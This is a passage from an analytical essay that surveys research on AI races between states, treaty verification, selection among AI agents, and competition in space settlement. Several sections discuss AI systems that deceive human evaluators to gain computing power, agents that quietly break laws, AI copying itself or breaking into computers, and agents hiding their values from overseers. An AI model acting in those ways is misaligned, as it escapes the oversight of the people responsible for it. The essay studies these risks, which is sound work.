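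Coordination would avoid giving one government so much power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and drew lots for fishing spots, then each moved along one spot a day. They monitored one another without an outside authority. States cooperated in a similar way on a larger scale when they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Military rivals find this harder because they often can't reveal their strength without reducing it. The United States, for example, would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the evidence could help an enemy target them. States also can't easily guarantee that they will keep an agreement. A country that gains territory in a peace settlement may use its new strength to demand more. Assadi suggests that cryptography could let states prove particular facts while keeping others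 secret, and that each state could deposit money that it would lose if it broke an agreement. But he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help honest states more than deceptive ones.

If defence were much easier than attack, cautious states could survive without a ruler or an agreement to restrain expansionist ones. The sea may have protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean from having to compete with farmers, but only until ships could reach them. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour attackers or defenders, on Earth or in space.

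Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He doesn't give numbers. With probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Someone equally confident about each condition would have to give each a probability of nearly 80% to bring the result below 1%.

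The bound holds only if competition is certain to produce an unwanted future when all three conditions are absent, which seems too strong an assumption. Competition might be too weak to determine much, or it might favour things that people want anyway, as Schmookler says it sometimes does. The formula is more useful as a list of conditions to look for. Few people expect a world government within the next few years, so a country that wants to be cautious about AI has to rely on coordination or defence.

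### Whether a country should race

The case for racing usually starts from the belief that artificial general intelligence would give the first country to control it the power to dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the resulting choice facing two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. They use the payoff numbers only to show which outcomes a country prefers.

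| Payoff to a country that | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | 3 | 0 |
| races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject two of the numbers. They lower the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race increases dangers that both would share. If development goes twice as fast, for example, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Even if countries could control their models perfectly, one that expected to lose the race might start a war.

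They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead in AI may not bring military dominance, and a rival that falls behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might lose control of it and so fail to gain dominance.

| Payoff after both changes | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
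|---|---|---|
| holds back | 3 | 0 |
| races | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, because racing is now only as good as holding back if the rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races. If a country's choice doesn't affect its rival's, even a small chance that the rival will race favours racing.

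Their case therefore also depends on the argument that racing provokes rivals. Suppose a country that races is certain to face a racing rival. Racing then has a payoff of 1, and holding back has a higher expected payoff as long as the chance that the rival will race anyway is below two-thirds. If racing makes a rival race only 60% of the time, that limit falls to 40%. These limits depend on the payoffs, which nobody has measured, but they show that a country can accept a fairly high risk of betrayal if its restraint influences the rival enough.

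Holding back would also be better if a race between two countries were worse than losing to one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of their numbers. Including it would help their case only if two racing countries are more dangerous than one. If a single reckless country would cause the same disaster, holding back gives no protection, as in Tan's model, and the danger doesn't affect the decision.

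How a rival would respond depends partly on whether China is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no full race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and developers released many of their models openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They add that the United States has loosened some of its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country intent on winning a race would be unlikely to do. This evidence can't rule out a secret programme. But if China isn't racing, American claims that it is could lead it to start.

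Supporters of racing can defend it on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could give up part of it to make AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the claim that a lead allows more caution. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States get so far ahead without a fight, or that the American government would use the lead for safety. Taiwan makes a fight more plausible, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers already disagree about its status.

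A country can also reduce the danger by sharing safety methods with its rivals, without slowing down or waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its systems. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

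### What inspectors would have to find

An agreement to slow down needs verification, which shows whether a country is complying, and enforcement, which penalizes cheating. As with companies, the other side has to detect a breach early enough to respond before the violator gains a decisive lead.

Suppose two countries pause development, and a lead of 12 months would be decisive. A country that secretly continues at full speed gains a month of progress every month. If its rival needs four months to restart, inspectors must discover the breach within eight months. If the agreement allowed both countries to continue at half speed, a cheat would gain only half a month of progress every month, and inspectors would have 20 months. A slowdown is therefore easier to police than a pause. Both deadlines would shorten if AI accelerated research, because each month of cheating would produce more progress.

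Large data centres are easier to find than small ones, but both papers on racing predict that better algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without large data centres. Inspectors who look only for large ones would then miss more and more dangerous projects.

A country could also rig the inspectors' own tools. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a fictional disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to experts but accept fake warheads as real, so that a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. Software that reports what AI chips are doing would be open to the same trick.

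False alarms are a problem too. If each inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, a programme of 40 inspections a year has a 55% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Countries could tolerate a false accusation that led to a second inspection, but not one that led to an attack.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, first covertly or with cyberattacks and only as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but warn that better security could defeat the milder forms of sabotage, leaving only missiles. A country might then fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. Economic sanctions would be safer but slower, so states would have to detect a project earlier.

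### How long defence can last

Inspectors will probably miss something eventually, so a cautious state also has to be able to survive a rival's lead. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and devote the same share of output to their rivalry, and that taking territory requires 20 times the resources needed to hold it. The slower-growing country is secure until its rival's economy is 20 times as large as its own. If the rival grows 10 percentage points a year faster, it reaches that size in about 30 years. If taking territory requires only twice the resources needed to hold it, the rival has a large enough lead in about seven years. If AI widened the growth gap to 100 percentage points, even a twentyfold defensive advantage would last only a little over four years.

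Conventional defence therefore gives a cautious state time, just as withdrawal protected Schmookler's tribes until better transport made their refuges reachable. It protects the state permanently only if the rival loses its growth advantage or defence keeps getting cheaper relative to attack.

Nuclear deterrence depends less on the size of a state's economy. By Assadi's figures, North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its output suggests. Deterrence requires that enough of a state's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent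 system would struggle to overcome.

A cautious state would have to keep those countermeasures ahead of its rival's AI, along with the defences of its power grid, communications and computer networks. Rendall and colleagues favour research into forms of AI that help defenders more than attackers. If narrow systems are good enough for defence, a state could develop them quickly while delaying more general ones. If defence requires AI as capable as the attacker's, a state can't fall far behind and remain secure.

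## Selection among AI agents and the copying of winning strategies

People run the companies and states described so far, but AI agents could also compete with one another for customers, computing power or eventually resources of their own. The agents that people copy most would make up a growing share of the total, and careful agents could disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of them.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition over the coming decades is likely to favour selfish AI agents. He began with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which apply to anything that varies and spreads.

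| Condition | What it requires | How AI agents could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | individuals differ | companies give their agents different goals and limits |
| Retention | later versions resemble earlier ones | developers adapt existing agents instead of starting afresh |
| Differential fitness | some variants spread faster than others | customers buy more of the agents that work best |

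Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general and other companies to copy it. He doubts that the usual reasons animals cooperate would protect people. Agents would have no reason to return favours once people had nothing to offer them, and AIs that favoured their relatives would favour other AIs.

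An agent that is willing to break the law has more options than a law-abiding one, but this is an advantage only if using them increases its average earnings. Suppose the law-abiding agent earns 100 a week. The law-breaking agent earns 105, but inspectors catch it in 1% of weeks, which costs its owner 300 each time. It averages 102 a week and gradually takes over. If inspectors catch it in 2% of weeks, it averages 99 and dies out.

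Selection on such small differences can still be fast if generations are short. If agents multiply in proportion to their earnings, a variant that earns 2% more than the rest needs about 230 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That takes about four and a half years if companies replace their agents every week, and less than eight months if they replace them every day.

### Who decides which agents spread

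Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that AI evolution differs from animal evolution on each one. Mutations in DNA are mostly small copying errors, while changes to AI systems come largely from engineers who have some idea of what a change will do. Developers also borrow from rival systems and replace whole designs at once, so a useful trait doesn't stay in one family line. That could help caution, since a developer can copy a safety method from a slow system into a fast one.

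The biggest difference from natural selection is that people choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Breeders have made dogs friendly and obedient, and developers could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of Boudry's talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* An obedient dog's genes are "selfish" only in the technical sense that its obedience helps them spread, and the dog has no desire to dominate anyone.

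This is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish agents, but selection by buyers protects the buyers better than it protects bystanders. People have also bred aggressive dogs, because some owners wanted them. A company may prefer an agent that quietly breaks the law on its behalf, and that agent can obey the company perfectly while harming everyone else.

People who breed AI systems may also lose control of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. A figure in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates why breeding AI may be harder than breeding animals. Farmers have selected for traits, such as milk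 yield, that don't help an animal escape their control over its reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system harder to control.

Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders also have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. An agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of failing this way in a test of 10,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

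Both sides agree that AIs which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Selection would favour the systems that were hardest to remove, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, in centuries of trying. The two sides disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this is not yet evolution, which would also require an escaped system to have a lasting supply of computing power and its copies to differ in ways that they passed on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for this, because regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can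 tell the two apart.

### Programs that design their successors

Engineers may not remain the main designers of AI systems. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) models a population in which AI programs design the next generation and people decide each program's fitness, defined as the amount of computing power its descendants receive.

The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. Each program proposes various successors with fixed probabilities, and development never returns to an earlier point on the tree. If y(t) lists the amount of each program in generation t, F contains their fitnesses and Q contains the probabilities with which each program designs each successor, then

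y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

Without mutation, natural selection can't lower a population's average fitness. In Harris's model the average can fall, even towards zero, because a program may design successors worse than itself. A program's eventual success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. A's line is three times as large after one generation, but B's is larger from the fourteenth generation on and eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

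A program that designs its successors carefully could therefore win in the long run despite a poor start, but only if the people allocating computing power kept it running while the competing program looked much better.

Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach. A weaker condition requires only that each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η times the maximum. If η is 10%, that mean could be as low as a tenth of the maximum.

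Convergence to the maximum works against any trait that people don't reward. If two lineages start out equal and one multiplies 1% more slowly because its programs are cautious, the cautious lineage's share falls to 27% after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. Making caution more common doesn't help, because a program's fitness in this model doesn't depend on what the others do. The model therefore leaves out the mixtures, clusters and conditional strategies that protected caution in earlier models. Harris acknowledges that the model has no communication, coalitions or strategic interaction between AIs, and that programs can't combine their code.

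People may also unintentionally reward a trait they don't want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Selection then maximises both. If capability contributes at most 10 points and deception at most 2, the best honest program scores 10 and the best deceptive one 12. If both programs started in equal numbers, the honest program's descendants would make up only 14% of the total after ten generations.

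This result depends on programs being able to deceive without losing capability. If deception took effort that a program needed for its work, or if evaluators caught it often enough and cut off the programs responsible, an honest program could have the highest fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, though he notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The tests also wouldn't favour restraint unless they measured it.

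A high average also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Programs far below the maximum become a vanishing share of the population, but some may remain, and a single badly behaved program could be enough to cause one.

### Copying without giving up one's values

In the race models, imitation often eliminated caution because careful developers copied hasty ones. But copying could also protect careful actors if they can adopt a rival's methods while keeping their own aims. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) bases an argument about the long-run future on this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence, there is a counterpart that a similarly sized group of people could use to gain about as much.

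Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. We can treat the people as 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, all 100 competitors are in the same position and can expect equal shares of influence in the end, so people together can expect to keep 99%. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. It works for other starting shares too, so people who started with half the resources could expect to keep half.

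Christiano uses "influence" to mean influence that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. Under his assumption, people can therefore keep their values, but not necessarily their caution. If the AI gains influence by skipping safety tests, people have to skip them too. They can be careful again once the competition is over, if their haste did no lasting damage.

The symmetry argument needs a zero-sum game, in which the total is fixed, so whatever one competitor gains, the others lose. It can fail when a competitor is able to destroy what they are all competing for. Suppose the AI can take a gamble that gives it a 10% chance of controlling everything and a 90% chance of destroying everything. The gamble raises its expected share from 1% to 10% and lowers the people's from 99% to zero. Any of the 99 groups could copy the gamble, but that would only expose the other 98 to the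 same danger.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. They fall into five groups.

| Source of the problem | Ways the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
| People can't pass on their values | AI may be hard to align; values may drift over generations; other problems of alignment may remain |
| People are vulnerable | a rival can threaten their lives; it can manipulate them; some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others |
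| The game isn't zero-sum | bargaining may favour some values over others; reckless agents may accept a risk of ruin |
| People pursue influence less single-mindedly | unaligned AIs may be more united in the short term; people also want things other than long-run influence |
| Unusual possibilities | competitors may act differently if they could be living in a simulation |

Some of these failures are limited in size. If the AI invests all its resources in long-run influence and people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't undermine the basic argument. In the comments on his essay, the researcher Wei Dai replies that even a one-time loss could take away much of the future's value, if people would have invested more after thinking about it properly.

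Wei Dai also sees a conflict between keeping an AI under control and letting it compete. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, so it may lose to an AI that follows no one's wishes. People also can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replies that he means broad wishes, such as making money that the user still controls, and that the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources are worth having. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano relies on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

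I think Wei Dai has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least for systems whose users check each important decision. Checking takes time, and a rival without a user doesn't need it. If an AI could settle most decisions by predicting what its user would approve of, the delay would shrink, but the user would have to trust those predictions.

Christiano adds in his replies that people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He accepts that making the assumption true is a research goal, for which he would like a better name. The list of failures is useful for that goal because each one is a specific problem that people could try to solve. As a forecast, the assumption requires a great deal to go right at once.

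### Waste that nobody wants and waste that somebody does

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values would survive very long-run competition even if people had solved the technical problem of alignment. He expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive by then, but this alone wouldn't eliminate human values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour and the parents' values direct it. AIs could similarly do all the work while serving what people care about.

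Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two threats to such a future. One is a race in which rivals waste resources trying to get ahead of one another. As in the prisoner's dilemma, all of them would gain from an agreement to stop, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make such agreements easier.

The other threat comes from agents whose values give them an advantage. The extreme case is an agent with *locust-like values*, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even for making paperclips, would refuse to copy that strategy because it would destroy what the agent was competing for. The locust-like agent would gain nothing from an agreement to stop the waste, since the waste is what it wants. If it also values weapons for their own sake, it would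 gain nothing from an agreement to end an arms race either.

Other bargains may be possible. Suppose a conflict would let the locust-like agent burn 60 units out of 100 and leave its opponent with 30, after the opponent had spent 10 on defence. Both would prefer a settlement in which the first burns 65 and the second keeps 35. But the first agent would still burn most of the resources, and if it grew faster within its own territory, it would eventually have a reason to break the settlement.

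Carlsmith admits that he chose the example to defeat any agreement. Real competition may never produce an agent exactly like the one he describes, but it could produce a similar one gradually. An agent that begins by seeking power for some other purpose may come to value power in itself, and if that helps it grow, selection will favour agents that value power slightly more. While people still allocate the computing power, whether this happens depends on what they reward, as in Harris's model.

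There may also be no single most competitive kind of agent. Carlsmith points out that whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. Where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no strategy wins everywhere, and a cautious one could survive in the places that suit it.

### Handicaps that grow and handicaps that don't

Differences milder than a taste for waste could also put good values at a disadvantage. Carlsmith mentions moral constraints, the need to protect fragile human beings, the effort of keeping values from drifting, and rivals that act without stopping to think. He doesn't estimate how large these disadvantages are, but it matters a good deal whether they slow an agent down once or permanently.

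If two agents start with equal resources that grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and one stops growing for five years to reflect on what it wants, its rival will end up 65% larger. That ratio stays fixed once the reflective agent resumes growing, so it keeps 38% of their combined resources however long they compete. If the agent never stops, but a moral constraint lowers its growth rate to 9% a year, it takes 50 years to fall equally far behind. After 500 years, it has less than 1% of the total.

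| Handicap | Share after 50 years | Share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| a single five-year pause | 38% | 38% |
| growth slower by one percentage point a year | 38% | 0.7% |

Cautious developers can survive a period of reflection if it ends and if nobody can seize everything in the meantime. Checking every new step forever is closer to a pause that never ends.

Moral constraints don't necessarily put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that never lies may find more partners than one that lies whenever it can. But a ruthless agent can be honest only when honesty helps it, so the constraint is an advantage only if others can tell that the honest agent is bound by it. Inspecting an AI's code might one day make that possible. If nobody can check, the ruthless agent has all the honest agent's options and more, as in Hendrycks's argument.

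The cost of keeping a fixed number of people alive and comfortable becomes trivial as an economy grows, as with the single pause, but their vulnerability doesn't shrink in the same way. A rival that can release an engineered disease can threaten a rich civilisation as easily as a poor one, and an AI that has nobody to protect can't be threatened with disease in return.

### Limiting the competition

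Where no agreement is possible, Carlsmith sees preventing or limiting the competition as the main remedy. People could ban the creation of agents with locust-like values or stop them from becoming powerful. Broader measures would restrict reproduction, growth, technical progress, military power or the settlement of space.

Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also stop harmless ones. Like a world government, it could become a tyranny or stagnate. Selection would also continue inside it, since its officials and AI systems would compete for influence. People who favour such control tend to imagine their preferred version of it, but the version they get may be different.

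How much control is worth accepting depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith allows that a world of locust-like agents could have some value. The agents would have to build spaceships and keep getting more intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. Competition might also maintain a great variety of agents, as it does in nature. But he thinks people shouldn't risk such a world because it could plausibly be very bad, and he concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits, at least on locust-like values.

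A questioner at the talk suggested that markets are a case where competition rewards goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money, so if locust-like agents owned most of the economy, efficient markets would supply them with fuel.

His narrow remedy is more attractive than the broad ones, but he doesn't discuss how hard it would be to apply. An agent that gathers resources for a good purpose and one that gathers them for their own sake may behave identically for a long time, particularly if the first is copying the second. An authority would therefore have to examine what agents value rather than what they do, which is hard with today's AI systems and would be harder with ones that had a reason to hide their values.

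Waiting for clearer evidence is dangerous too. A locust-like agent that starts with 1% of all resources and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else has half of them after 46 years. It has less than a tenth for the first 22 years, so the case for the limits would look weak during the period when they would be easiest to enforce.

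## Competition to settle space

Limiting competition would be easiest while everyone still lived in one solar system. After settlers leave for other stars, a warning takes years to reach them, and enforcing it takes longer. Writers on this subject consider timescales from a few centuries to billions of years, so their conclusions don't carry over directly to the next few years of AI development. But space is a useful case for the theory because it is simpler than a market. The territory is empty as far as anyone knows, and nothing can travel faster than light. The economist Robin Hanson has also worked out what selection would favour at the frontier.

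### Seeds and oases

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlement as a repeating cycle. A *seed* is a spacecraft that can build a colony from local materials. It lands at an *oasis*, such as a star with usable matter around it, and the colony grows until it can launch seeds of its own. Dust, radiation and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, and later arrivals are too weak to try another.

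Suppose a colony waits s years and then launches N seeds, which fly x light-years at a fraction v of the speed of light. The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v. If it takes A launches for one seed to survive the flight, each colony leaves N/A successors on average. The settlers who stay at the frontier are those who

maximise x/T, provided that N/A is at least 1.

Suppose every frontier colony leaves ten successors. Some colonies could launch earlier or aim further and leave only two, but their descendants would reach the next empty oases first. Selection keeps favoring faster colonies with fewer surviving successors until only one seed from each colony survives.

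In an invented example of the trade-off, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and a tenth of them survive each 10 light-years of travel. A colony's growth slows as it uses up the best local resources.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Frontier speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10 light-years | 80 | 12.5% |
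| 90 | 100 | 20 light-years | 130 | 15.4% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 260 | 11.5% |

The second strategy wins the race, although 99 of its 100 seeds perish. A more prudent colony could launch 100 seeds at oases only 10 light-years away and expect ten successor colonies. But it would advance at 9% of the speed of light, and faster settlers would soon take every oasis ahead of it.

Frontier settlers would also put far more resources into making their seeds sturdier. If only one seed in a trillion survives, halving the rate of loss along the way raises the odds to one in a million, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

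Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Settlers in a hurry use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. A slower wave could live on what they leave, but at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached only about half as much volume at any given time.

### What the wildfire needs

Hanson's result assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, that settlers differ in what they value or their values can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving, so nobody can overtake the leaders with a new invention, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to eliminate every slower strategy.

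In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. That is a modest claim for a model that others often cite as describing the natural outcome of competition in space.

The chapter also identifies a period when coordination could prevent the race. While the economy around the Sun is growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after settlers who break the rules. Once growth and invention there slow, new expeditions can no longer catch a fast-moving frontier.

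Even if nobody prevents the race, competition at the frontier doesn't fully determine how people live in the regions behind it. Hanson points out that settlers can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to colonies that have no chance of catching up with the frontier. People who stay at those colonies can develop them and repel later arrivals. A region's way of life would then depend, long after the frontier has passed, on what the first settlers chose to leave behind, and selection would have had only a weak influence on that choice.

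### Expanding first and pursuing other aims later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, took this idea much further in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then pursue their other aims.

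The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions, but any probe must already carry a vast amount of technical and astronomical data. Shulman suggested that the instructions might increase that data by a billionth. Since data would make up little of a probe's mass, he suggested, this might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years, or about four days, behind. Differences in the spacing of stars or a few unlucky collisions would matter far more.

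The trillionth is a guess, but the argument can hold even if the guess is far too low. If the penalty were a million times as large, the Eudaimonians would arrive 10,000 years late after a journey of ten billion years. They could lose some galaxies as a result, though chance could easily produce delays of a similar size.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far the Locusts can get ahead. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them, but the race ends long before it covers that distance.

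Selection also needs variation, and digital copying produces very little. Suppose a probe carries three copies of its goals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption at a given point, and uses the version that most copies share. The chance that two copies fail at the same point is about three in a trillion. Error correction of this kind protects the goals from accidental changes but not from deliberate ones. If the AI in charge of a colony persuaded itself to adopt a different goal, the same process would preserve the new goal just as reliably.

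Hanson accepted much of this in a comment. He agreed that settlers with a large share of the early frontier could control a large share of the resources left at the end, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

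Shulman's reply applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space, so it too supports the claim that good aims can survive competition, but not that caution can. The Eudaimonians would behave as expansionists for billions of years. At first they would even burn resources to expand faster, as their rivals would, and they would stop only when too little empty territory was left to justify it.

### How much speed is worth buying

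Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates how much speed a civilisation could buy if it could convert matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a share of the speed of light is

√(1 − f²).

| Share of resources used as fuel | Speed (share of light speed) | Number of probes, compared with the first row |
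|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 20% |
| 99% | 99.995% | 2% |

Raising the fuel share from 90% to 99% cuts the number of probes by nine-tenths and adds half a percentage point to their speed. A settler without rivals would have little reason to do that. It could make sense in a race, because over a billion light-years the faster probes would arrive about five million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

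Dust and radiation limit how fast probes can go. Sandberg considers an extreme limit, so close to the speed of light that photons left over from the Big Bang would produce particles when they hit the probe. To reach it, a civilisation would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as it needs for 87% of the speed of light, and the solar system alone could supply the energy for that lower speed. He concludes that reaching high speeds would use up very little of the territory settlers could reach. Settlers might still waste a great deal by launching huge numbers of probes, either because few survive the journey or because each extra probe adds a chance of winning when everyone is already travelling at the speed limit.

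Sandberg and Hanson disagree about waste largely because they assume different distances between stops. Hanson's settlers stop often, and his later chapter assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg's probes can go straight to other galaxies. A journey of 10 billion light-years takes 500 million generations if settlers stop every 20 light-years, but only 1,000 if they stop every 10 million. With fewer generations, selection has far fewer opportunities to change the settlers' values. Hanson's assumption of frequent stops is more plausible inside a galaxy, where stars are close together.

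Sandberg also finds that when two groups leave the same place at the same time, the richer one can take everything, provided it knows the other's plans. It sends equally heavy probes to the same targets and uses its extra resources to make them faster. Suppose one group has 60% of the resources and the other 40%, and each builds probes with a total mass equal to 10% of the combined resources. The richer group's probes fly at 98.6% of the speed of light and the poorer group's at 96.8%, so the richer group arrives about 19 years earlier at a star 1,000 light-years away. A cautious group with most of the resources could therefore launch somewhat later and still arrive first, but its lead is smaller for nearer stars, at only 68 days for a star 10 light-years away.

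### Concerns that can't wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians can postpone making people happy, but Jim Buhler argues that settlers who want to prevent suffering can't postpone everything they care about. This argument is part of his Grabby Values Selection Thesis, which holds that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations and AIs with the most territory will tend to have those values. Buhler expects this selection to be much stronger among groups within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless a civilisation's values become fixed early.

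He compares two groups of settlers. One values only happiness and can expand without worrying about any suffering it causes. The other also wants to prevent suffering, so it has to deal with at least three concerns as it expands.

| Concern | Why it can't wait | When settlers would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with other civilisations | they need a plan before the first encounter | mostly before launch |
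| Suffering in the AI systems that run the expansion | it would happen during the expansion itself | at every colony, if kinder systems work more slowly |
| Corruption of their values | someone might take over their project and cause suffering on purpose, or an error might do it by accident | before launch, and again wherever a colony checks its goals |

The third column, which Buhler doesn't discuss, greatly affects the total delay. Suppose checking a colony for suffering and corrupted goals takes one year. If settlers stop every 20 light-years, they fall 5,000 years behind in crossing 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. If they stop every million light-years, they fall 10,000 years behind over 10 billion light-years. A century of preparation before the first launch puts them a century behind, however far they go.

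In the discussion of his essay, Shulman argued that probes and factories would do far less computing than a settled star, so any suffering during the expansion would be small compared with the happiness that followed. That would satisfy someone who weighs suffering against happiness, but people who think preventing suffering comes first might still decide not to expand at all.

Buhler also considers whether concerned settlers could join a less scrupulous group and make it more careful from inside, but he expects that group to push out anyone who slows it down much. He is deeply uncertain about how strong the overall effect is, and he accepts that Shulman's argument works fairly well for settlers who mainly want to create happy lives.

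### What a late start forfeits

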